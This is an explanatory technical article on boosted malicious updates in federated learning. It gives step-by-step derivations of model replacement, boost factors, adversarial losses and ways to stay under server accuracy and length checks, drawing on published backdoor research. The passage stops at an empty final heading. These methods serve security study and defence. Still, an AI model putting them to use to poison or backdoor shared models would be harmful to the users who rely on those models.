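# Boosted malicious updates in federated learning: how one participant can dominate the average, and how clipping and robust aggregation respond

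## Federated averaging and what a malicious participant can send

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay on many separate phones or in many separate organisations. A central server keeps the model. Participants download it, train it for a while on their own data and send back the changes, which the server averages to produce the next version. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because the messages people type are ideal for training a keyboard to suggest the next word but contain a lot of private information.

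The server can check little about an update because it receives only a long list of numbers from each participant, without the data or training that produced them. A participant who wants the shared model to make a particular mistake can train for that mistake, enlarge the resulting update so that averaging does not dilute it, and send it to the server. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues showed in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (July 2018) that one participant, selected for one round, could plant a hidden behaviour in the shared model with this method. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (November 2018), by Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, one participant in ten made the model mislabel a chosen image while it still learned its main task.

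### One round of averaging

Each participant is a client, and the shared model is the global model, G. G can be treated here as a long list of numbers, the model's parameters. The image classifier that Bagdasaryan and colleagues attacked had 2.7 million parameters.

At the start of a round the server picks some clients at random and sends them G. Each client trains its copy by stochastic gradient descent, which means nudging the parameters, one small batch of examples at a time, in the direction that reduces the model's error. It may go through its data several times. Then it subtracts G from the trained copy, and the difference is its update. The server multiplies each update by a weight and adds the results to the old model:

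G_next = G + Σ a_i × update_i

Here G_next is the global model at the start of the next round, update_i is the update from client i, and Σ sums over the clients selected in this round. The effective weight a_i is the fraction of client i's update that reaches the global model.

Suppose a model has two parameters and the global model G is (2, 5). A client's training produces (2.3, 4.6), so its update is (0.3, −0.4). If the client's effective weight is 0.1, the update moves the global model by (0.03, −0.04).

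In the scheme of McMahan and colleagues, a client's weight is its share of the training examples, so a client with 600 examples out of 6,000 has a weight of 0.1. Bagdasaryan and colleagues add a server learning rate, η, that controls how far the model moves each round, and they divide by the number of all participants, n, including those not selected that round. Each selected client's effective weight is then η/n. Their image experiment had 100 participants, with ten selected per round and η = 1, so each selected client had a weight of 0.01, and the ten together moved the model only a tenth of the way towards the average of their local models. Bhagoji and colleagues selected all ten of their clients every round, with a weight of 0.1 each. An attacker who sends an ordinary-sized update therefore loses 90 per cent of it in the Bhagoji experiment and 99 per cent in the Bagdasaryan experiment.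 To make up for this loss, the attacker multiplies the update by a boost factor before sending it.

Whether averaging neural networks' parameters works can depend on where their training started. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition models, each on its own 600 images. The average of two models performed badly when they had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, it did better on the full training set than either model alone. Federated averaging meets this condition because every client starts the round from the same G. The attacker also starts from G, so it can work out what its change will do when the server adds it to G.

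### Length, direction and honest disagreement

An update has a length and a direction, and defences that check single updates mostly use one or the other. The length, or L2 norm, extends ordinary distance to many dimensions. It is the square root of the sum of the squares of the update's numbers, so the update (0.3, −0.4) has length 0.5. The server can shrink any update whose length exceeds some limit, a defence called norm clipping.

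Cosine similarity compares the directions of two updates. It is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, divided by the product of their lengths. The result is 1 when the updates point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. For example, (0.3, −0.4) and (0.6, −0.8) have a cosine similarity of 1 although the second is twice as long, and (0.3, −0.4) and (0.4, 0.3) have a similarity of 0. Multiplying an update by ten makes it ten times as long but doesn't change its cosine similarity to any other update, so a server that checks only direction will not detect boosting.

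Honest clients send different updates because their data differ, which makes an attacker harder to detect by either measure. One person might type about football and another about tax law, and one phone might hold ten times as many photographs as another. Such data are called non-i.i.d. (not independent and identically distributed). McMahan and colleagues considered this a defining feature of the setting and wrote that a single user's data will not be representative of the whole population.

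*Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (2018) measured the effect on an image classifier. In every layer of the network, the trained parameters drifted further from the reference as the clients' data went from identical mixtures to two classes of image per client, and then to one. The paper attributes this drift to the distance between a client's data distribution and the population's, measured by how much probability one would have to shift, and how far, to turn one into the other.

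An unusual update is hard for a defender to judge because it may come from an attacker or from a person with unusual data, and learning from such people is the reason for using federated learning. *Coward* (2025), which proposes a way of detecting backdoors, reports a test with very uneven data in which one client trained the model to respond to a hidden pixel pattern. That client's update was slightly shorter than most of the honest ones. An attacker who then multiplied it by ten or a hundred would make it much longer and so easier to detect.

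Late in training, directions become unreliable for a different reason. Honest updates scatter around zero, so their average nearly vanishes and its direction is mostly noise. According to *Secure-CHG* (2026), a proposal for a defended form of federated learning, about half of the honest updates will then have a negative cosine similarity to the average, and a malicious update that looks like random noise will be no easier to tell apart. This assumes that the attacker imitates the noise perfectly. An update that carries a planted behaviour must differ from noise somewhere, though perhaps in so few of its millions of entries that the overall cosine similarity hardly changes.

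Bhagoji and colleagues deliberately gave their clients identically distributed data, because honest updates are then similar and a malicious one is easier to spot. In that respect, their experiments were harder for the attacker than most real deployments would be.

### What the attacker controls

The attacker in both 2018 papers is an ordinary client whose software someone has taken over, for instance with malware on a phone. Bagdasaryan and colleagues let this attacker control the client's training data, its training procedure (including the learning rate and the number of passes over the data), and the resulting model weights, which it may alter before sending. It may also change its approach from round to round. It cannot control the server's averaging rule, and the other clients train honestly. Bhagoji and colleagues are stricter in some ways, allowing exactly one malicious client, which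 cannot see what the others are about to send.

*Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) still makes these assumptions. Malicious clients have full control over local training but cannot access honest clients or the server's test data, and their updates only have to have the right shape. However, the paper assumes that 10 to 20 per cent of clients collude, rather than a single attacker.

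The attacker also knows the current model because the server sends it to participants, which makes this a white-box attack.

How much one client matters depends on the kind of federation. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey, distinguishes cross-device learning, with up to hundreds of millions of phones, from cross-silo learning among organisations such as hospitals, most of which take part in every round. According to the survey, one compromised phone may be insignificant, while one compromised organisation could have an enormous effect. The malicious client that Bhagoji and colleagues study is one of ten and takes part in every round, which makes their setting closer to cross-silo learning.

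### Poisoned data and poisoned updates

An attacker can corrupt the model by altering either the local training data or the update it sends. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the training examples, for example by relabelling pictures of cars as birds, and then runs the standard training software. In model poisoning, the attacker can send any update, however it was produced.

Model poisoning can achieve anything that data poisoning can, since the attacker could send the update that the bad data would have produced. It is less clear whether the reverse holds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* conjectured in 2019, without a known formal proof, that model poisoning is strictly stronger.

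In a word-prediction task with about 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 8 malicious ones to make the model produce the attacker's word half the time. With data poisoning alone, they needed 400 according to the paper's introduction, or 2.5 per cent of all participants (about 2,000) according to its results section. The two figures disagree, but both are at least 50 times as high as 8. Bhagoji and colleagues also found mislabelled data ineffective, even when a client held about as many mislabelled examples as ordinary ones.

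One advantage of data poisoning is that feeding bad examples to a device may not require tampering with its software, so many more clients might be able to do it.

Papers use these labels slightly differently. *SoK* (2025), a survey and benchmark of attacks and defences, adds a hybrid category and describes model poisoning as mainly a way to degrade the whole model. The two 2018 papers use the term for attacks that cause specific errors chosen by the attacker, which is the meaning relevant to boosting.

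### A ruined model, one wrong answer, a backdoor

Some attackers only want the model to fail. The American standards institute NIST (2025) calls this availability poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Others call such attacks untargeted, or Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for a component that may output anything. Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* that a single client can do a great deal of damage this way under plain averaging. This damage lowers the model's accuracy, so anyone who monitors accuracy will notice it.

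A targeted attacker wants a model that works well, so that people deploy it, and that makes errors only where the attacker has chosen. The malicious update must therefore change the model's behaviour in those cases and leave it mostly unchanged elsewhere.

The smallest target is a single example. Bhagoji and colleagues tried to make the global model classify one picture of a sandal as a sneaker, using Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. In a second data set, drawn from the American census, they tried to have one high earner classified as a low earner. Most of their experiments target one example, and some target ten. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues consider the threat limited, because one wrong answer would hardly affect a service. That seems right for a video recommender, but less so when the attacker can choose a particular person's face or a particular malicious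 program as the input to be misclassified.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen, while ordinary accuracy stays normal. In most of the literature, those inputs are a whole class that share a feature. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained an image classifier to label green cars as birds, and a word predictor to finish a given sentence with a given word. They call these semantic backdoors. The feature is already part of the scene or sentence, so an innocent user can trigger the backdoor without knowing it exists. A pixel-pattern backdoor works only if someone first adds a pattern to the digital image. Herath and colleagues use sunglasses, which fall between the two because anyone can put them on before facing a camera.

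A backdoor is harder to plant than a single error because the model must respond to new examples of the feature as well as those the attacker trained on. Researchers therefore report both the accuracy on clean inputs and the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs with the feature that receive the attacker's answer. For the car backdoors of 2018, this rate came from 1,000 test images, but these were rotated and cropped versions of three photographs that the attacker had not trained on.

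Attacks that ruin the model and attacks that cause targeted errors can overlap. If the attacker chooses a feature that is present in nearly every input, a backdoor on that feature amounts to ruining the model.

### Secure aggregation

Many systems deliberately prevent the server from inspecting each update before averaging, even though inspection would be a natural defence, because an update can reveal the data behind it. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) give a simple example in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*. A keyboard model often has parameters specific to a single word, and training changes them only if the user has typed that word. Anyone who sees the update can therefore tell from its non-zero entries which words the user has typed.

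The server does not need to see individual updates, because the averaging formula uses only sums. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. Clients hide their updates with random masks that cancel when the server adds the results. Suppose three clients hold the numbers 4, 7 and 2, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100. The first two clients agree on a random mask of 30, which the first adds and the second subtracts. The first and third do the same with 51, and the second and third do the same with 12. The clients then send 85, 89 and 39, each of which looks random by itself. Their sum is 213, which wraps around to 13, the sum of the original numbers.

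If a phone loses its connection, some masks are left uncancelled in the sum. To allow for this, the clients first split the secrets behind their masks into shares and distribute them, so that enough of the remaining clients can together reconstruct what a missing client would have cancelled. A second mask on every update prevents the server from using this step to unmask a client that was only late. *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) describes the protocol as tolerating the loss of up to a third of the devices midway and less than doubling the amount of data sent.

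These measures keep clients' updates confidential, but they don't stop a client from sending a malicious one, because masking hides a boosted update as well as an ordinary one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore consider secure aggregation helpful to the attacker. Since the server cannot inspect individual updates, checking their length requires additional cryptography. If the new global model starts classifying green cars as birds, the server cannot trace the change to the client that caused it.

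## Why one scaled-up update can dominate the average

Averaging gives the global model some protection against a malicious client. Bhagoji and colleagues tested this by adding 1,000 copies of one picture, all with the same wrong label, to the training data of one client out of ten. The client trained in the ordinary way and sent its update without enlarging it. The global model did not learn the wrong label, even when the copies were varied by adding a little random noise to the pixels. Earlier work cited in the paper reported that about 50 mislabelled examples can be enough when one party trains a network on all the data in one place.

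### Dilution

The malicious client's local model probably learned the wrong label, but its update had a weight of only 0.1 in the average. The other nine clients, which held correctly labelled pictures, had a combined weight of 0.9. Every client then started the next round from the new global model, so the attacker lost most of its progress each time.

In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, an attacker who only poisoned its data and took part in a single round also failed to plant a backdoor. When the trigger was a pixel pattern, the model labelled 10 per cent of the marked images as birds, the rate expected by chance, since a tenth of the images are birds. This kind of attack gets weaker as the server selects more clients per round. But it works immediately in an older form of distributed learning, where the server applies each participant's update directly to the shared model without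 diluting it.

Boosting cancels the dilution, and the averaging formula shows how large the boost has to be.

### Solving for the attacker's update

Suppose the attacker has trained a local model, X, that gives its chosen wrong answers, and wants X to become the new global model. Let a be the effective weight of the attacker's update. Let H be the honest clients' contribution to the round, that is, the sum of their updates, each multiplied by its weight. The averaging formula then becomes

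G_next = G + H + a × (attacker's update)

Putting X in place of G_next and solving for the update gives

attacker's update = (1/a) × (X − G) − (1/a) × H

The difference X − G is the update that the attacker would send if it followed the rules. Multiplying it by 1/a cancels the server's multiplication by a, so the boost factor γ is 1/a. The second term would cancel the honest contribution, but the attacker cannot compute it without seeing the other clients' updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore drop this term. Their attacker sends (1/a) × (X − G), and the server arrives at

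G_next = X + H

"How To Backdoor Federated Learning" describes an attack called model replacement, in which a participant scales up its update so that the averaged model ends up close to the attacker's own. The server weights each update by η/n, where η is the server learning rate and n is the number of participants, so the attacker multiplies its update by n/η to cancel that weight.

The new global model is the attacker's model, X, plus the honest clients' contribution in that round, H, so it resembles X more closely when H is small. Early in training, honest clients are learning the same common patterns, such as frequent words and simple shapes, so their updates are similar and H is large. Near convergence, each update mostly reflects the peculiarities of one client's data. These differences largely cancel in the average, so H is small.

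Bagdasaryan and colleagues conclude that model replacement works in any round but is more effective when the global model is close to convergence. Bhagoji and colleagues describe boosting the whole update as ineffective before convergence, though they report no experiment testing this. *SADBA*, a 2025 conference paper by Feng, Lai and colleagues, cites earlier experiments in which too strong a backdoor early in training ruined the model's ordinary accuracy. In the paper's own attack, malicious clients mainly train harder once the global model has converged.

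H also depends on how far the server moves the model each round. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image experiment, each of the nine honest clients had a weight of 0.01, so H was 9 per cent of their average update. Bhagoji and colleagues used ten equally weighted clients, nine of them honest, so H was 90 per cent of the honest average. The same boosted update would therefore come much closer to replacing the model in the first system, even if the honest clients behaved identically in both.

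### An example with ten clients

In a small example, ten clients each have an effective weight of 0.1, and the model has two parameters. One client is an attacker who wants to shift the global model by (0.3, −0.4), which has length 0.5. Across the nine honest updates, the first coordinates run from −0.02 to 0.06 and the second from −0.03 to 0.05, both in steps of 0.01. The first coordinates sum to 0.18 and the second to 0.09, so after weighting by 0.1, the honest contribution H is (0.018, 0.009).

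Without boosting, the attacker sends (0.3, −0.4) and contributes a shift of (0.03, −0.04), which has length 0.05, a tenth of what it wanted. With γ = 10, it sends (3, −4), and the model moves by (0.318, −0.391). The table also gives the results for boosts of half and twice the exact value.

| Boost factor | Attacker sends | Length of its update | Global model moves by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | (0.048, −0.031) |
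| 5 | (1.5, −2) | 2.5 | (0.168, −0.191) |
| 10 | (3, −4) | 5 | (0.318, −0.391) |
| 20 | (6, −8) | 10 | (0.618, −0.791) |

With the exact boost, the attacker misses its target by H, a distance of about 0.02, or 4 per cent of the shift it wanted. If training has only just begun and every honest update is ten times as long, H is (0.18, 0.09) and the same boosted update moves the model by (0.48, −0.31). The first parameter then moves 60 per cent further than the attacker wanted, and the second falls more than a fifth short.

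Boosting also makes the malicious update easier to detect. In this example, no honest update can be longer than 0.08, while the boosted one has length 5. A server that can see individual updates could easily identify it, though real honest updates vary far more than these.

### Boosting before the model has converged

An attacker can succeed without replacing the whole model. Bhagoji and colleagues trained their malicious client only on the picture of the sandal, labeled "sneaker", while the nine honest clients trained on the ordinary task. The malicious client then multiplied its update by ten. The global model's confidence in the wrong answer rose from 0.63 in round 2 to 0.93 in round 3 and 0.99 in round 4, and the model still learned its main task.

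Training had barely started, so H was large, but here it contained the ordinary learning that the attacker had left out. The global model received the attacker's full change towards one wrong answer plus nine tenths of the honest clients' average update, and the two were mostly compatible.

Bhagoji and colleagues report that boosting harmed the global model's performance when the malicious client had trained on ordinary and mislabelled pictures together, because the boost enlarges the whole update and not just the malicious part. After boosting, the model takes the attacker's full step on the ordinary task plus nine tenths of the honest average. If the attacker's ordinary learning resembles everyone else's, the model moves almost twice as far as it should in every round, which helps explain the damage. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also boost an update that contains both tasks, but in their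 image experiment the honest clients add only 9 per cent of their average, and the attack takes place in one round. An attacker can also adjust how it combines the two tasks during training.

Bhagoji and colleagues tried to reduce the attacker's error by estimating H. A client that takes part repeatedly can see how far the global model has moved since its last turn, subtract its own contribution, and assume the honest clients will contribute the same amount again. Starting the attacker's local training from G plus this estimate, instead of from G, raised the confidence in the wrong answer from 0.63 to 0.82 in round 2 and from 0.93 to 0.98 in round 3.

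They also tried subtracting the estimated honest contribution from the finished update, as the full solution of the averaging formula requires. This made the attack less successful, and the global model had trouble converging. The paper doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that cancelling the honest contribution in every round also cancels what the honest clients learned in that round. The model would then have to learn its ordinary task from the attacker alone.

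The attacker can also compensate for the dilution during training, by searching for an update δ such that the model G + aδ gives the wrong answer. Bhagoji and colleagues call this implicit boosting. It did much worse than multiplying the update after training, and achieved the wrong answer in only 4 of 10 rounds. It also needed about 2,000 training steps per round, which took about four times as long as an honest client's training, and the server might drop a client that is always late. The slow progress makes sense, since changing δ by some amount changes the model by only a tenth of that amount.

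### Why choosing other weights does not help

The server cannot limit the attacker by choosing different fixed weights, such as giving every client the same weight whatever the size of its data set. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves this for computers in one distributed system that send gradients, the directions in which to change the parameters. The algebra is the same for client updates.

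Suppose the server combines n updates v_1, …, v_n into

F = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + … + a_n v_n

where the weights are fixed and none of them is zero. The lemma states that, for any vector U, a single malicious client can make F equal to U.

To prove it, let client n be the malicious one and let it send

v_n = (1/a_n) × (U − a_1 v_1 − … − a_{n−1} v_{n−1})

The server multiplies this by a_n, which leaves U minus all the honest contributions, and then adds the honest contributions to get U. The same argument works for a malicious client in any other position.

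In the ten-client example, the attacker would send (2.82, −4.09) instead of (3, −4). A tenth of that is (0.282, −0.409), and adding H gives exactly (0.3, −0.4).

This is the full solution from the model replacement derivation, with the term for the honest clients left in. The lemma is about exact control, which requires that term, so Blanchard and colleagues assume that the attacker knows every other update. An attacker in federated learning usually doesn't, and therefore misses its target by H, the honest clients' ordinary progress. An attacker who only wants to ruin the model doesn't need to know the other updates, because any sufficiently long vector in a harmful direction is enough.

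Lowering a client's weight does not remove its control over the average. To have the same effect on the average, a client with a weight of 0.001 has to send a vector a hundred times as long as a client with a weight of 0.1, but plain averaging does not limit the length of updates. The server could set the malicious client's weight to zero, but it would first have to identify that client.

The lemma's proof assumes that the weights are fixed before the updates arrive. It therefore does not apply to norm clipping, which reduces the weight of an update that is too long, or to Krum, a rule from the same paper that selects one update by its distance to the others. Against such rules, the attacker can no longer use this particular attack to get whatever result it likes, but that alone does not make them safe.

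### One attacker in one round

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on two tasks. The first, the car task, used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They divided its 50,000 training images unevenly among 100 participants, so that each had more of some classes than of others. Besides green paint, they used a racing stripe and a vertically striped background wall as the feature that makes the model label a car as a bird.

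The attacker had 640 ordinary images, the same number as every other client, and between 9 and 27 images with the feature. It mixed 20 backdoor images into each training batch of 64 so that its local model would learn the backdoor without losing the ordinary task. It made six passes over its data, compared with two for honest clients, but started at half their learning rate and cut the rate tenfold after every second pass. The low learning rate keeps X close to G, which matters because the attacker then multiplies X − G by 100.

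No honest participant had images with the backdoor feature. According to the paper, the attack does not require this, but the model loses the backdoor faster when honest participants have similar images.

The second task was predicting the next word in Reddit posts from November 2017. Each of 83,293 users with 150 to 500 posts was one participant. The server selected 100 of them per round to train a network with 10 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,000 words. For instance, the attacker wanted the model to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". The attacker took 1,000 ordinary sentences, put its own sentence at the end of each training sequence, and trained the model to predict only the last word. Varying the text before the sentence made the backdoor work in different contexts.

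The attacker used a boost factor of 100 in both tasks. This equals n/η for the image task, where n is 100 and η is 1. For Reddit, n is 83,293 and η is 800, so n/η is about 104, and a boost of 100 moved the model about 96 per cent of the way to X.

The experiments ran for five rounds without an attack, then one round in which the server selected a single malicious participant, then more rounds without an attack. In both tasks, accuracy on the backdoor rose to almost 100 per cent immediately after the malicious round, and accuracy on the ordinary task did not fall. The backdoor then faded gradually, at a rate that depended on the sentence or feature.

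The Reddit result is less surprising given how easy it is to learn one fixed answer to one fixed sentence. Word predictors get only about 20 per cent of words right in general because many different words can follow most phrases.

A single update can also carry more than one backdoor. When the attacker trained on ten backdoor sentences at once, the global model reached at least 90 per cent accuracy on each right after the attack, and its accuracy on the main task fell by less than 1 per cent. However, each additional sentence increased the norm of the attacker's update.

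The pixel-pattern backdoor took more preparation because the attacker needed 20,000 ordinary images to train its local model. With fewer, the model classified almost every image as a bird. The attacker then used model replacement to plant this backdoor too.

### Boosting too little or too much

To compute the exact boost factor γ, the attacker has to know its own effective weight, which the server may not reveal. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that an attacker can instead increase γ a little every round and measure how well the global model responds to the backdoor. This requires the attacker to take part in more than one round.

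The attacker does not need the exact scaling factor. In a test on the word-prediction task, γ = 100 gave 100 per cent backdoor accuracy. Smaller factors also gave high accuracy, and larger ones did not break the model's ordinary performance.

An attacker who boosts by γ moves the global model a fraction aγ of the way from G to X, so half the exact boost takes it halfway. Smaller factors can be enough, probably because the model predicts whichever word has the highest score, and the attacker's word may come out on top well before the model reaches X. Too large a boost takes the model past X in the same direction. In the Reddit experiment, X was so similar to G that the model probably still worked well after some overshoot. A larger or less careful change would leave less room for error.

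A smaller scaling factor helps the attacker by keeping the update shorter. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that it also improves the submitted model's performance on the ordinary task. This matters if the server tests each submission separately, because the test happens before averaging shrinks the boosted change to its intended size.

Zawad, Ali and colleagues (2021) found boosting less useful to the attacker in *Curse or Redemption?*. When they multiplied malicious contributions by 5 and by 10, the attack success rate rose only slightly and the model's accuracy fell. They did the rest of their experiments without boosting, partly because a server could recognise the enlarged updates as outliers.

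The two papers appear to conflict, but they may have tested different situations. Zawad and colleagues do not state how many malicious clients were in the boosting test. In their first main experiment, half of the clients in each round were malicious. If the boosting test used the same share and the server weighted all clients equally, the malicious clients would together have moved the model halfway to their goal without any boost. A factor of 5 would have moved it two and a half times the full distance, and a factor of 10 five times. Ordinary accuracy would suffer, and the success rate would have little room to rise. In the paper's tests of defences, unboosted attacks already succeeded on 96 per cent of marked inputs when the task was recognising handwritten characters, and on all of them when it was judging the mood of tweets.

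The same boost factors would be modest for a lone attacker. The server selected 10 to 20 clients per round, depending on the task, so the exact boost would have been in the same range. The finding is therefore weaker evidence about one client acting alone than about a group whose members each boost as if they were alone.

A group of attackers can avoid this by sharing the boost. When the server selected several malicious participants in the same round, Bagdasaryan and colleagues had them divide their updates so that these added up to a single backdoored model. Feng and colleagues do the same with k malicious clients, each of which multiplies its update by n/η and divides it by k. In the ten-client example, two attackers would each send (1.5, −2), of length 2.5, instead of one sending an update of length 5. The attackers need to communicate, because each has to know how many of the others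 the server has selected.

### A test from 2026

García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2026) used the same boost factor, n/η, when comparing defences in *Resilient Federated Chain*. They tested on CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST, handwritten digits from EMNIST, and celebrity photographs from CelebA, which the model classified by whether the person was smiling. Training lasted 100 rounds, with 75 clients in each. The scenario has at least one malicious client, so there may have been more than one attacker.

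The malicious client either trained on wrong labels to ruin the model or planted a backdoor triggered by a white box in the corner of an image. The table shows accuracy in the last round under plain averaging.

| Data | No attack | Boosted update from wrong labels | Boosted backdoor: ordinary accuracy | Boosted backdoor: attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
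| Fashion-MNIST | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| EMNIST | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| CelebA | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

Wrong labels reduced the CIFAR-10 and EMNIST models to the accuracy of random guessing among ten classes. The Fashion-MNIST model's accuracy averaged only 0.51 over the last ten rounds, so its good final accuracy was luck.

In the backdoor tests, the model still gave the attacker's answer for 59 to 79 per cent of the marked images under aggregation rules that García-Márquez and colleagues say resist the attack, though with much higher loss. On CelebA, those rules did about as badly as plain averaging by this measure. The gap was clearer on the other data sets. On CIFAR-10, for example, the share was 86 per cent under plain averaging and about 60 per cent under most of the resistant rules.

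Accuracy on the ordinary task was also less stable than in the single-round experiments of 2018. On CIFAR-10 it averaged 0.69 over the last ten rounds of one backdoor run and 0.40 in another, although both runs ended above 0.8. The attack continued throughout training in these runs, and the attacker risks lowering ordinary accuracy each time it overwrites the model, whereas an attacker who boosts a single update takes that risk only once.

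## Combining the ordinary training loss with the attacker's goal

Boosting determines how much of the attacker's change reaches the global model. What that change does depends on what the attacker trained for. Bhagoji and colleagues start from a count. The attacker chooses r examples, x_1 to x_r, and a wrong answer τ_i for each. It wants the next global model to give as many of these wrong answers as possible:

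goal = number of examples x_i for which G_next answers τ_i

In most of their experiments r is 1, so the count is either 0 or 1.

### From a count to a loss

Gradient descent cannot increase this count directly. Each step depends on how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the count, and such a change almost never alters which class gets the highest score. The count stays at 0 and then jumps to 1, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

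Bhagoji and colleagues therefore replace the count with cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. A classifier gives each possible answer a probability, and the cross-entropy for one example is −log p, where p is the probability of the answer it is supposed to learn. In ordinary training that is the correct answer. The adversarial loss uses the attacker's answer instead:

L_adv = −log p(τ_1 given x_1) − … − log p(τ_r given x_r)

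If the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.01, the loss for that example is 4.6. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.99 it is 0.01. Because the loss falls smoothly, the attacker can tell which way to change the parameters even while the model still strongly favors the correct answer. The loss also keeps falling after the wrong answer becomes the most likely one, so further training widens its lead. Honest clients then have to undo that lead before the model gives the correct answer again.

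### Training through the average, or boosting afterwards

The adversarial loss should be low for G_next, but the attacker has to predict that model because it does not exist yet when the attacker trains. The simplest prediction ignores the honest clients' updates and estimates G_next as G + aδ, where a is the attacker's effective weight and δ is the update it will send.

In implicit boosting, the attacker puts this prediction into the loss and trains δ directly, so that L_adv(G + aδ) becomes small. By the chain rule of calculus,

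gradient with respect to δ = a × gradient with respect to the model's parameters

Under plain gradient descent, the small weight a therefore shrinks both each change to δ and the effect of that change on the predicted model. With a = 0.1, a training step moves the predicted model only a hundredth as far as an ordinary step at the same learning rate. This helps explain why implicit boosting was so slow and failed in most rounds.

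In explicit boosting, the attacker trains a copy of G as an honest client would and multiplies the finished update by 10. Implicit boosting has the same aim, and with plain gradient descent it would produce the same sequence of predicted models and the same boosted update if the attacker raised its learning rate by a factor of 1/a², here 100. With Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter, the factor would be about 10. The poor result for implicit boosting may therefore be due as much to the learning rate as to the method.

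### Predicting what the honest clients will send

A better prediction includes the honest clients' contribution, H, which a returning attacker can estimate from the global model's recent movement. If the attacker starts local training from G plus this estimate, it computes its gradients near the point where the global model will probably end up. In round 2 of the sandal experiment, the estimate made the model more confident in the wrong answer, which corresponds to a fall in the adversarial loss from 0.46 to 0.20. By round 4 the estimate made almost no difference, since the model was nearly certain of the wrong answer without it.

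The gain was larger for a variant that alternates between training for the wrong answer and training to look honest. With this variant, confidence rose from 0.17 to 0.47 in round 2 and from 0.34 to 0.89 in round 3.

Blanco-Justicia and colleagues note that the estimate should be accurate near convergence, because honest updates are then small and change little between rounds. But when H is small, there is also little to correct. The estimate is probably most useful early in training, in a federation where the same clients return every round, as they did here. If the server draws new clients from a large population each round, the last round's movement predicts the next round's less well.

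### Training for the wrong answer alone

Bhagoji and colleagues mainly used Fashion-MNIST, a data set of 28-by-28-pixel images in ten classes, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Their three-layer network reached 91.7 per cent accuracy when trained centrally. They stopped federated training when the global model reached 91 per cent accuracy or after 40 rounds. The attacker took only five training steps on the sandal image before boosting its update.

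The global model still learned its ordinary task, but the attacker's local model was a much worse classifier than the global one. The adversarial loss does not penalize this. A model can reduce that loss by learning something specific about one sandal, or by becoming more likely to label every picture "sneaker". The nine honest clients' updates then have to correct the resulting errors.

Combining the two losses did not always preserve ordinary accuracy. The second data set, Adult Census, describes more than 40,000 people from the 1994 American census, and the task is to predict whether each earned more than $50,000 a year. The attacker made the global model misclassify one randomly chosen person with high confidence, but ordinary accuracy fell from 84.8 per cent to about 80 per cent. This drop is more serious than it looks because around three quarters of the people earned less than $50,000,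 so a model that always gave that answer would score about 76 per cent. The attack removed roughly half of the global model's advantage over that rule.

Accuracy also suffered on Fashion-MNIST when the attacker chose ten examples instead of one.

However, training only for the wrong answer does not have to damage the model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues did much the same with their word predictor, computing the attacker's loss only on the last word of its chosen sentence, and accuracy on the ordinary task did not fall. Their attacker started with a tenth of the honest clients' learning rate and could stop once the backdoor loss fell below a set limit. The model's structure probably helped too. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, made up 94 per cent of its parameters, and a client changes only the embeddings of words in its own data. An attacker can therefore teach such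 a model one sentence while leaving most of it unchanged, whereas in the census model the same parameters help to classify everyone.

### Adding the ordinary loss

To protect ordinary accuracy, the attacker can train on both goals at once:

L = λ × L_adv + L_ord

L_ord is the ordinary cross-entropy on the attacker's own correctly labelled data, and λ sets the weight on the wrong answer the attacker wants. Bhagoji and colleagues used λ = 10. They added the ordinary loss because a server might test each client's model separately and reject one with poor accuracy.

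In one experiment, the objective also included a small penalty for differing from honest updates. A malicious model passed the accuracy test if its accuracy was within 10 percentage points of the comparison model's. The model trained on the full objective passed in 10 of 15 rounds, and the global model still learned to classify the sandal as a sneaker. A model trained on the adversarial loss alone never passed.

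The effect of λ is easiest to see in a model with two parameters. Let u be the step that reduces the ordinary loss fastest, and v the step that reduces the adversarial loss fastest. These are the two gradients with their signs reversed. Suppose

u = (0.4, 0) and v = (−0.1, 0.3)

The two goals conflict over the first parameter, while only the adversarial loss depends on the second. Training on the combined loss moves the model in the direction

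u + λv = (0.4 − 0.1λ, 0.3λ)

A small step reduces each loss in proportion to the dot product of that loss's preferred step and the step taken. This dot product is 0.16 − 0.04λ for the ordinary loss and 0.10λ − 0.04 for the adversarial loss, so both losses fall if λ is between 0.4 and 4. Below 0.4 the adversarial loss rises, and above 4 the ordinary loss rises. If u and v had the same sign in the first parameter, any positive λ would reduce both losses.

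These directions change during training, which settles where λv and u cancel. A larger λ lowers the adversarial loss at that point and usually raises the ordinary loss.

### Where the two goals conflict

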